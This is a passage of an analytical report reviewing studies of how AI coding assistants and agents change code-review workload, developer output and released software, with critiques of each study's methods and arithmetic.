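The comparison is unfair to the AI, because the human sample contains only comments that led to a code change, while the AI sample includes comments that code authors ignored. The subjects of the AI comments that authors acted on closely matched those of the human comments. Other tools also focus on different subjects. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises a six-week trial of an assistant called RevMate with 59 reviewers at two organisations. The AI reported more bugs and maintainability problems, while people gave broader feedback on design.

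Meta's researchers tried to correct the imbalance with a tool that highlights the few places in a change that most need a person's attention. They tested it on 208 changes in which a human reviewer had found a real problem. One of the tool's top five picks matched the location of that problem in about 10% of the changes, compared with 3% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer. Some of its other picks may have been real problems that the human reviewer had missed. But a reviewer who read only the highlighted code would usually miss the problem that the human reviewer had found.

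Long changes strain reviewers' attention even without AI. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a blog post about the software company Lunar Logic, quotes a study of code review at Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, that predates AI assistants. Reviewers did best on changes of under 200 lines, and no review of more than 250 lines found more than 37 defects per 1,000 lines. The study didn't count the defects reviewers missed, so large changes might simply have contained fewer defects per line.

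The blog post concludes from the size of pull requests that Lunar Logic now catches fewer bugs. The average pull request was 232 lines in a project with little AI and 817 in a similar one where AI wrote all the code. The conclusion is plausible, but the post doesn't count missed bugs. There is still little direct evidence on how well reviewers stay attentive when reading AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to trust automated output too much.

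### Changes that no colleague reads

Skipping human review is the surest way to save reviewers' time. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can now serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people can. On this view, requiring a person to read everything an AI writes creates a bottleneck and only appears to provide assurance.

The first trials don't settle whether AI review is good enough for that. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), an AI model fixed programming problems from a set of 12, a model from another company reviewed the code, and the first model decided which comments to accept. In 40 completed runs, the review never changed whether the code passed a set of hidden tests. The experiment was tiny and didn't include human reviewers for comparison, so it's possible that they wouldn't have changed the results either. Passing tests is also only one sign of good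 code. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. Where AI agents took part in reviews, decisions were sometimes faster, but the reviews were no better.

In spring 2026, Meta began allowing some authors to approve their own changes. Its system uses the author's conversation with the coding agent to infer what the change was supposed to do, compares this with what the code does, and looks for risky passages. If it finds no problem, the author can confirm that the change is correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague, though some changes still get a review later. By late spring, 78 authors a week were confirming changes, and 76% of the confirmed changes were merged without waiting for a colleague.

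Maddila, Rashik and colleagues report that nobody had traced a defect to these changes, but Meta reversed 0.33% of them after merging, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Both rates are low, and the teams that chose to join may differ from the rest of the company. The paper doesn't give the number of reversals, so the higher rate could also rest on a handful of cases. Even so, the system was supposed to select safe changes, so their reversal rate should have been below average. The researchers also don't report how many hours reviewers saved or how much longer authors spent checking their own work.

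## Evidence from public code repositories

Open-source projects keep their code, pull requests and review comments in public, so researchers can follow thousands of authors and reviewers. These records can show how reviewers fare when other people start using AI, which the trials of review tools didn't test. But nobody assigns AI to open-source developers at random, and the records often don't show who used it.

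### Copilot's first year in Microsoft's projects

GitHub launched a limited preview of Copilot in June 2021. It supported Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go, but not other common languages such as Java, C and C#. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) used this gap in language support to make a difference-in-differences comparison. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who modelled how AI changes the structure of companies.) They followed 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft from July 2020 to July 2022, 1,660 of them mainly in supported languages and 1,095 in others.

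Compared with the other projects, those in supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code after the preview, 4.1% more commits and 4.3% more pull requests. Rework, meaning commits made after a pull request is first submitted, also rose by 2.4% for a given number of pull requests, or by 1.9% when the researchers compared only closely matched projects. In a month-by-month analysis, rework hardly changed for five months and was then 4% to 10% higher than just before the preview. However, the equation for that analysis leaves out the number of pull requests, so part of the later rise may reflect more submissions.

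Xu and colleagues treat rework as a sign of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make code harder to maintain. But contributors do the rework before the code is merged, so more rework could also mean that reviewers were keeping technical debt out.

To see who gained, the researchers followed 1,699 people who had contributed to several of the projects. They ranked these contributors by their number of commits before the preview and called the top quarter core contributors and the rest peripheral.

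| Contributors by past commits | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter (core) | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people contribute more, and that core contributors wrote less code because they had to review the results, but the figures support this less well than they seem to. If the conclusion were right, it would be a clear case of some people's gains reducing the output of those who review their work.

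The rise in reviewing is the weakest of these results. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% fall to a 14% rise, so it could be due to chance. There is better evidence that core contributors reviewed code in more projects than before, by about 5%.

The fall in core contributors' commits is too large to be chance, but extra reviewing can hardly explain it. By the researchers' own estimate, each core contributor reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. At half an hour per review, those 10 reviews would take five hours a year. Core contributors also submitted at least as many pull requests as before, as far as the data can show, so they may have been packing the same work into fewer commits. (The paper also gives a fall of 42.9% relative to other contributors, but this comes from a slip in converting logarithms, and the correct figure is about 30%.)

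The 43.5% rise among the least active contributors represents a small amount of code. Many people made no commits in a given month, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms. A 43.5% rise in that adjusted count means that someone who made one commit a month would now make about 1.9, and someone who made none would make about 0.4.

The records also don't show who used Copilot. According to Xu and colleagues, access to the preview went mainly to employees of Microsoft and GitHub and to maintainers of popular projects. Core contributors may therefore have had Copilot more often than peripheral ones, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. The peripheral contributors also had some familiarity with Microsoft's projects, since the researchers had selected people active in several of them. The tool was an early version of Copilot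 that predated coding agents.

### Why the busiest people seem to slow down

Ranking people by past output also invites regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually busy or quiet spells not to last.

Suppose no contributor has AI and each averages 20 commits a month in the long run, but in any one year half of them happen to make 30 a month and the other half 10. The next year, both halves average 20 again. The busier half seems to have lost a third of its output, and the quieter half seems to have doubled its output.

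A control group can correct for this if the researcher ranks its members in the same way. The busiest controls' output would also fall by a third, so comparing them with the busiest AI users would show no effect. But the equations published by Xu and colleagues apply the same monthly trend to all contributors, whatever their past activity. In the example, the controls as a whole still average 20 commits, so a researcher who compared the busiest AI users with that average would wrongly conclude that AI had cut their output by a third.

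The results look much like what regression to the mean would produce. The researchers ranked people by commits, and the change in commits falls steadily from the least active quarter to the most active. Pull requests, which they did not use for the ranking, show no fall among core contributors. Part of the pattern may still be real, but the data can't show how much. The project-level results, including the 2.4% rise in rework, don't have this problem because they don't depend on ranking people.

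### More reviewing or more coding?

Other studies of Copilot in open source agree that output rose, but they disagree about what senior developers did with their time. Xu and colleagues cite *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), in which Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers with access to Copilot shifted towards coding and away from managing projects and coordinating with others. The developers in that study were an elite group, the kind of people who usually maintain projects. Their commits rose by 5.5%, according to Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*

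This seems to contradict the finding that core contributors coded less and reviewed more, but Hoffmann and colleagues studied people who had Copilot themselves, while Xu and colleagues studied people on projects where anyone might have had it. Neither study measured maintainers' net time, which depends on both their own use of Copilot and other people's. Hoffmann and colleagues' evidence is more direct on the narrower question of what Copilot does for the senior developers who use it, because they knew who had access.

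Song and colleagues (2024) found that merged pull requests rose by about 6%, but the time needed to coordinate code integration also rose. This is consistent with the increase in rework in Microsoft's projects. But coordination time can include waiting, so it doesn't measure how many hours reviewers worked.

### Less experienced authors with coding agents

By 2025, agents were submitting whole pull requests on people's behalf, and these are easier to identify. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied 22,953 of them, from 1,719 human authors, in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*. "Vibe coding" here means directing an agent in ordinary language and checking what it produces. The pull requests come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub, and belong to projects that at least 100 users had bookmarked.

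The researchers split the authors into a more and a less experienced half. Pull requests from the less experienced half contained 2.15 times as many commits and changed 1.47 times as many files. They received 4.52 times as many review comments, had a 31% lower acceptance rate and stayed open 5.16 times as long. The differences appeared in most kinds of work, though their size varied. These are some of the largest:

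| Measure | More experienced authors | Less experienced authors |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per pull request, new features | 1.58 | 4.20 |
| Share accepted, documentation | 93% | 75% |
| Days until merged, routine upkeep | 0.61 | 2.83 |
| Review comments per pull request, routine upkeep | 0.13 | 0.86 |

Asdaque and colleagues conclude that less experienced authors produce more code with agents and leave reviewers to verify it. These pull requests took 5.16 times as long to go from submission to merging. The paper describes this as time reviewers spent evaluating them, but the data don't show that, because most of the time may be waiting.

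The number of comments is closer to a measure of work, but 4.52 times a very small number is still small. In routine upkeep, less experienced authors received fewer than one comment per pull request. The researchers excluded bots as authors but don't mention excluding review bots' comments, which could inflate the count.

The measure of experience is also unusual. Asdaque and colleagues divided each author's total commits by the age of their GitHub account. A student who made 300 commits in the year since opening an account would score 300. A programmer who made 1,000 public commits over ten years, but did most of their work in a company's private code, would score 100 and count as less experienced than the student. The researchers acknowledge that their score mixes activity with skill.

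Very active authors are also more likely to run the projects they contribute to. Someone who runs a project can often merge their own pull request within minutes, without any comments. That would produce high acceptance rates, short open times and few comments, even if the code were no better. The averages for the more experienced half fit this explanation well, but the study didn't compare authors within the same project or distinguish maintainers from outsiders.

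Even if the gap is due to experience, agents may not have caused it. New developers at Google received more than twice as many comments as their colleagues before AI tools existed. To show that agents widened the gap, the researchers would have needed pull requests from the same developers before they used agents, or from similar developers who never used them.

To find out what went wrong, Asdaque and colleagues read the 15 pull requests for new features that had drawn the most comments. In one, the agent's code ran into time limits on the project's automatic test system, and the author made many commits to adjust them. In another, the author struggled to fit a feature for user feedback into the project's existing privacy rules. In both cases, the author lacked knowledge of the project. But the repeated attempts to pass automatic tests mostly took the author's time and computing time, so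 a large number of commits doesn't always mean a large burden on the reviewer.

### Did only experienced developers gain?

The studies so far suggest that less active developers increase their output most. In a large study in the journal *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026) found the opposite for less experienced developers. They trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (small self-contained blocks of code) in the programming language Python. They used functions from 2018, before good AI tools existed, as examples of human code. They made AI versions by having one language model describe each function in words and another write new code from the description.

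They then applied the program to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of Python functions in the United States. The newest GitHub users used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for those who had been on the site longest.

To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared each developer's commits in quarters when they used more AI and quarters when they used less. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. Senior developers accounted for the whole increase, with 6.2% more commits, while early-career developers showed no significant gain. Only senior developers clearly used more new combinations of software libraries, the ready-made components that programmers build with. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI code and notice its mistakes. These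 results fit the earlier worked example in the case where missed errors do a lot of harm.

Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers, and they took more care than Xu and colleagues to avoid regression to the mean. They paired each developer who adopted AI with a similar one who had not, then grouped the pairs by the two developers' average past activity. This reduced the effect of one developer's unusually busy or quiet period on how the pair was grouped.

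| Pairs by past activity | Gain in commits, autocomplete | Gain in commits, agents working alongside the developer | Extra commits a week with those agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 85% | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | 26% | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 21% | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 21% | 62% | 13 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the percentage gains and each quarter's average past activity. The gap between developers narrows in percentage terms but widens in commits per week, where the most active gained about 15 times as much as the least active.

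That doesn't reconcile the two studies, because Daniotti and colleagues also reported percentages. The difference between activity and seniority may reconcile them, since both findings can be true if AI mainly helps veterans with little recent activity. Testing this would require gains broken down by seniority and activity together, which neither study reports.

The studies also compare different things. Demirer and colleagues estimated what happens when someone adopts a particular tool. Daniotti and colleagues used quarter-to-quarter changes in how much AI the same person used, but those changes may have causes that also affect how many commits the person makes. For example, a developer may use AI more while learning an unfamiliar part of a program, and make fewer commits during that time because the work is harder. The estimated effect of AI would then be too low, especially for early-career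 developers, who probably spend more time learning.

Mistakes by the program that recognises AI code also make the estimated gains too small. If the program made more mistakes with beginners' code, those mistakes could hide a real gain among beginners. Daniotti and colleagues describe their estimates as likely lower bounds and say their design is not ideal for establishing cause and effect. Their estimate of the overall gain has also changed since their 2025 draft, which put it at 2.4%.

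Another limitation is that the data end in 2024, before agents that work through a whole task came into wide use. The study by Daniotti and colleagues is good evidence against assuming that beginners always benefit most, but it can't show who benefits from the agents of 2026. The researchers also counted commits without examining their quality or the time spent reviewing them.

### From commits to released software

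Demirer and colleagues ran the broadest study of how much extra code becomes finished software, following more than 100,000 developers across several generations of tools. They matched each adopter with someone who had submitted a pull request on the same date a year earlier, because non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

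| Gain after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 31% |

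The last column gives the study's headline results, which Demirer and colleagues round to 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. These are sums of autocomplete estimates, from people who adopted Copilot in 2022, and agent estimates, from people who adopted agents in 2025. If the effects multiplied instead, the gain in commits would be about 230%, but releases would still have risen far less than commits.

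The gain in releases also depended on the tool. It was 29% for developers who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code, but close to zero for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's agent for working alongside the developer. Demirer and colleagues point out that Claude Code users may have been more skilled to begin with. Few developers make releases, so these estimates rest on much smaller samples than those for commits.

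People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted either of two tools that don't use AI. In the long run, commits were 14% higher for subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, and 23% higher for users of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer. The researchers treat the 14% as no lasting effect. Docker itself may have made people more productive, so 23% is probably the most that timing could explain. Subtracting it would leave a gain of 13% for autocomplete and 86% for agents working alongside the developer. The estimate for autocomplete is therefore much less secure than the one for agents.

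### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

The earlier calculation of how review limits output uses this study's estimate of the elasticity of substitution. The estimate is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the next stage. Demirer and colleagues based it on the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code, while agents help at several stages at once.

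The researchers started with the 228% gain in lines of code and used the CES formula to predict the gains at five further stages, from files to releases. At each stage, the formula combines the previous stage's output with an unchanged amount of human work. It has two unknowns, the elasticity and how much a small gain at one stage adds to the next, and the researchers assumed that both were the same at every stage. The predictions came closest to the measured gains with an elasticity of 0.25 and a 1% gain at one stage adding about 0.75% at the next.

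| Stage | Gain predicted with these values | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The model fits well for one so simple, but it has two adjustable numbers fitted to only five results. The low elasticity comes mainly from the first step, where a 228% gain in lines shrinks to a 51% gain in files. If the calculation starts from files instead, an elasticity of 1 fits the remaining four results about as well as 0.25. An elasticity of 0.25 implies a low ceiling on what more code can achieve, while an elasticity of 1 implies no ceiling. Demirer and colleagues call the production function highly stylised and the evidence suggestive.

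The estimate also doesn't measure code review in particular. The study counts pull requests when developers open them, before anyone has reviewed them. With autocomplete, the gain had already shrunk from 228% to 11% by then. Most of the loss therefore happened while developers were turning lines of code into pull requests, so reviewers' limited time can't have directly caused it.

Review could matter more with agents that work alongside the developer, because these agents increased the number of pull requests much more than the number of releases. Some of that difference may come from pull requests that reviewers rejected or hadn't yet reviewed. But a release also needs testing and planning, and a team that releases monthly may put more changes into each release.

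Agents working alongside developers raised output at the middle stages (files, commits and pull requests) by more than the autocomplete results would predict. With the same two values, the model underestimates these gains by about two thirds. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents help directly with later stages, and expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow as agents improve. For developers who adopted Claude Code early, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

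More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to try them than before.

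Code can also create work after it is merged. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026) found that developers later changed or replaced agents' code more often than code written by people. The agents' code may have been faulty, or people may have given agents work in parts of the program that change often.

### Faster and less detailed reviews

Reviewers overloaded with agents' code may check it less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for this in 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they made 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

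This could be carelessness or good judgement. All four agents in the study received updates during 2025, so reviewers may have found less to object to in their code. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which faults to look for. The study had no comparison group of people who reviewed only human code, and its researchers don't claim to have shown a cause.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Reviews in the projects with agents became faster, less detailed and more likely to end in approval. The same happened in the projects without agents, so studying only the first group would have led to the mistaken conclusion that agents caused the change.

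Agents seemed to change how authors presented their work. Pull request descriptions became 77% longer, and authors tested their code somewhat more, while the amount of coding stayed about the same. More testing should save reviewers time. Longer descriptions may also save reviewers time if they explain the change, but may slow them down if an agent has added details they don't need.

The comparison projects had no visible agent activity, but their developers may still have used AI to write or review code without leaving a trace. Awan's result is therefore good evidence that the arrival of agents in a project didn't make its reviews less detailed, but AI could still be one reason reviews changed everywhere.

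## Evidence from companies' internal records

Public repositories often don't show when a developer started using AI, or which planned feature a change belongs to. Companies usually have records of both, because they pay for the tools and track planned work. Researchers with access to these records can follow a piece of work from the first line of code to the finished feature. But outsiders can't check the data, and companies that measure their engineers closely may be better run than most.

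### Hundreds of firms that adopted AI at different times

The broadest study of this kind, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), followed about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data come from Jellyfish, the company that tested a review bot on its own engineers, and combine about 300 million events from coding platforms, calendars, staff records and the usage logs of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They also include issues, which are entries that describe a piece of work such as a bug to fix, and epics, which group issues into whole features or projects. A team closes an issue once the code is in use, so closed issues measure finished work better than pull requests do.

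The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which allows a staggered difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose one firm adopts a coding agent in June and another in December. From June to November, the second firm shows how output changes without the agent. Once the second firm adopts an agent in December, firms that still have none replace it in the comparison.

Chen and Stratton make the usual assumption that early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. They defend it by arguing that the timing of adoption depends largely on how a firm buys software. Firms gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small trial, and some take much longer than others for reasons that probably have little to do with their growth. This is plausible, but a firm with ambitious plans might hurry the purchase through, and its output would have risen anyway, making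 AI's effect look too large. If engineers were already using AI privately before their firm adopted it, the effect would look too small.

These are the estimates in the version of August 2026:

| Outcome | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Issues and epics completed | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

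Only one of the increases in code from assistants, the one in commits, was statistically significant, while all three increases from agents were. They are smaller than the gains Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, probably because Chen and Stratton measured the effect on a whole firm, including employees who rarely used the tool.

Finished work may still have risen, though the estimates for agents rule out an increase of more than 12%. That limit is far below the 30% rise in lines of code but about half the 23% rise in pull requests. Many articles about the study, including Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), reported "no significant increase" as no increase.

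A gain could also be hidden if issues got larger or the workforce shrank. Chen and Stratton trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time didn't change after firms adopted AI. They also found no significant change in employment. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. If a firm had cut its engineers by 10% and completed as many issues as before, output per engineer would have risen by 11%, and the estimates don't rule that out.

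### What changed between versions

The results changed considerably during 2026. Jellyfish announced a preliminary version covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, saying that coding had become faster and code quality did not seem to have suffered. By August, Chen and Stratton reported that with agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

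Another version followed on 14 November. The November figures here come from the software developer Chris Woodruff's newsletter account of its results, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German programming podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample of 720,542 developers at 655 firms.

| | August version | November version |
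|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| End of the data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code, with agents | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests, with agents | +23% | +35.7% |
| Issues completed, with agents | At most +12%, not significant | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for completed issues is higher than the largest increase consistent with the August version. Five more months of data are a likely reason, since by August 2026 firms had used agents for longer and the agents had improved, which should have raised the average effect after adoption. But the set of firms also changed, and Woodruff doesn't explain why 63 fewer remain. The change in the estimates therefore doesn't measure how much agents improved between March and August.

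In the November figures, completed issues rose a little over a third as much as pull requests did. The summary "more code but no more software" is therefore out of date, although most of the extra code still didn't lead to extra finished work.

### Where the extra code goes

According to Woodruff, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. These figures must come from separate estimates, because a total can't grow by less than both of its parts. Comments per change rose by 38.6%.

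Chen and Stratton explain the slowdown with a model in which AI affects both how much code people submit and how good it is. More code and worse code both add to the reviewers' work, but worse code reduces output more. Suppose reviewers can get through 100 rounds of review a week and each pull request needs 1.25 rounds, so the team finishes 80. If AI doubles submissions without changing their quality, the team still finishes 80 and the rest wait. If lower quality means each pull request needs 1.5 rounds, the team finishes only about 67.

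The firms apparently responded by moving people from coding to reviewing. Woodruff reports that the labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, while the labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. In the example, 43% more reviewing would let the team finish 95 pull requests a week, even with the worse code. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, which suggests that each one took about 6% more work to review (1.434 / 1.357) and that most of the extra burden came from the number of changes.

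These two percentages show roughly who gains time and who loses it. The table applies them to three invented developers.

| Hours per week | Before: coding | Before: reviewing | After: coding | After: reviewing | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior who seldom reviews | 25 | 2 | 19.3 | 2.9 | −4.8 |
| Typical developer | 20 | 5 | 15.5 | 7.2 | −2.4 |
| Senior who reviews a lot | 12 | 12 | 9.3 | 17.2 | +2.5 |

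People lose time if they review for more than about 31 minutes for every hour they code. Developers at Google averaged about three hours of reviewing a week in 2016, and most people with that load would be well below the threshold. The few who do most of the reviewing would be above it. The calculation assumes that AI changes everyone's work by the same percentages, but a senior developer might save more coding time than average or receive a larger share of the new reviews.

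The slower reviews don't seem to have been careless. Reviews became longer and drew more comments, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. These results led Woodruff to withdraw a claim, made two days before writing about the study, that most teams respond to a flood of AI code by approving it without reading it. But bug reports miss many problems, and the study has no data on system failures.

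Stricter rules could also have lengthened reviews. Chen and Stratton interviewed 21 engineers, one of whom said their employer began requiring a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code after AI-generated changes caused failures. Such a rule would slow reviews even of good code. The delay would still be a consequence of adopting AI, but managers could drop the rule more easily than they could improve the code.

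Faros AI, which competes with Jellyfish in selling engineering analytics, published similar figures in 2025, reporting that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer review times. Teams that adopt AI heavily differ from others in many ways, and Faros AI sells a product for finding bottlenecks, so its figures add little to the study of Jellyfish's customers.

### Why firms can't simply add reviewers

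Woodruff reports that in 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. If review is the bottleneck, assigning more people to it may not help much, because only a few may know why a particular part of the program works as it does.

Suppose a company has 60 engineers but only two know its billing code well, and reviewing changes to that code takes 80% of the time they have for review. If those changes rise by 35.7%, reviewing them would take 109% of that time. The two engineers' backlog would then grow without limit, according to the queue formula. If the other 58 engineers had time to spare, the company's records would still show ample reviewing capacity overall.

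Familiarity with the code is a soft limit on who can review it. The high share of familiar reviewers partly reflects companies' practice of sending changes to people who know the code, so it doesn't prove that others couldn't review them. Bacchelli and Bird's survey suggests that unfamiliar reviewers would be slower and give shallower feedback. They would also learn the code by reviewing it, so a company that accepted slower reviews for a few months might end up with more people who could review it well. Using an agent could instead reduce that number if developers learn less about the code by directing the agent than by writing the code themselves.

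### Two projections to 2031

In the November version, Chen and Stratton use their model to project software output over five years, and Woodruff gives the results of two scenarios. If reviewers keep working at their current speed, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

In both scenarios coding keeps getting faster, and only what happens to review differs. The first scenario's plateau also occurs only if extra code can't make up for scarce reviewing, which was uncertain from the GitHub records. The first scenario also leaves out the possibility that AI will write better code that needs less checking.

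The second scenario is also optimistic in counting faster review as a gain, because it assumes that the reviews remain as good. Woodruff points out that a company can cut approval times either by making changes easier to understand or by letting software approve them, and the two look the same on a manager's chart. Trials of review tools found only small or uncertain savings of reviewers' time, so review would have to improve much faster than it did there for this scenario to hold. The two projections are better read as a measure of how much depends on review than as forecasts.

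### A company told to double its output

One study shows how a single firm copes, which an average over hundreds of firms can't. It examined a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, and the researchers consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

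The analysis covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. The monthly cost of Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 over the nine months to April 2026.

Only part of that increase can be attributed to AI. A difference-in-differences comparison with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed puts the gain at about 12% at adoption and 46% at the level of use typical of April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred for everyone at the same time. Better models, AI review or pressure to meet the target could all have contributed, but the data can't separate their effects.

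Even the 46% is uncertain. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest users gained nothing, but engineers with more work to do also have more reason to use AI. The same problem affects a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers by Heilman and colleagues (cited by He and colleagues), which found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most. At the company with the target, two stricter comparisons gave average effects of adoption of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

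People don't seem to have inflated the count on a large scale, for example by cutting one change into three, even though a target gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes rose faster than other kinds of work, to 2.6 times their old level, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from AI-written code.

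### Gains at every level of seniority

He and colleagues also compared people with different job titles. At this company, staff and principal engineers rank above senior engineers.

| Level | Developers | Increase in pull requests after adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor | 163 | 27% |
| Senior | 110 | 42% |
| Staff | 55 | 39% |
| Principal | 16 | 38% |
| Management | 42 | 86% |

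The gains don't differ significantly between the four levels of engineer, so these figures don't confirm that juniors gain most or show that seniors do. They come from the researchers' simpler model, which gives larger effects than the one that allows for month-to-month changes across the company, so the ranking matters more than the size of each gain. The result for managers probably reflects a low starting point, since most had been writing little code. Even so, some of the new pull requests came from people who would otherwise have been free to review.

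The effect of AI depended more on the age of the code than on the seniority of its author. Developers who adopted AI submitted 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits the trial by METR, in which AI slowed down veterans working on large, mature projects. At a company like this one, a junior developer on a new product could gain far more than a senior developer maintaining the original one, and the reverse could happen if they swapped assignments.

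### Twice as many changes per reviewer

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. From these figures, He and colleagues calculate that the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
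|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The doubling overstates the increase in what people reviewed, because it counts pull requests that no one looked at. The number of pull requests with a human reviewer rose by about 60% per reviewer (3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89 / 1.5 ≈ 1.58), and the number with a commented review rose by only about 10% per reviewer. By the same arithmetic, the total number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

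The researchers' counts for individual reviewers are consistent with this. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. The study doesn't show how many hours reviewing took. It also doesn't break the reviews down by seniority, so it can't show how much of the load fell on the senior engineers whose own output had risen by about 40%.

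Review also became slower for the code that people did check. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They received 9% more human comments but no more rounds of review. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with AI-written code, not that authors had to redo it. But reviewers may also have taken longer to return to each change because their queues were growing.

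Across the company as a whole, the slowest tenth of merged changes took more than 66 hours from first commit to merge at the worst point in 2025. That figure had dropped by early 2026, but only because more changes were skipping human review, so the drop did not mean that the bottleneck had gone. Among changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth still took over 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge.

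This looks like the careless reviewing that Woodruff had expected and didn't find at Jellyfish's customers. One explanation is that this company was an extreme case, since it had a public target and let AI approve some changes. In the November version, 79.1% of firms used AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Averages could also hide similar behaviour at other firms. At this company, the average number of human comments per pull request rose after June 2025 even though fewer pull requests received a commented review. A rise in average comments across hundreds of firms therefore doesn't prove that every change got more scrutiny.

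### What steady merge and revert rates can show

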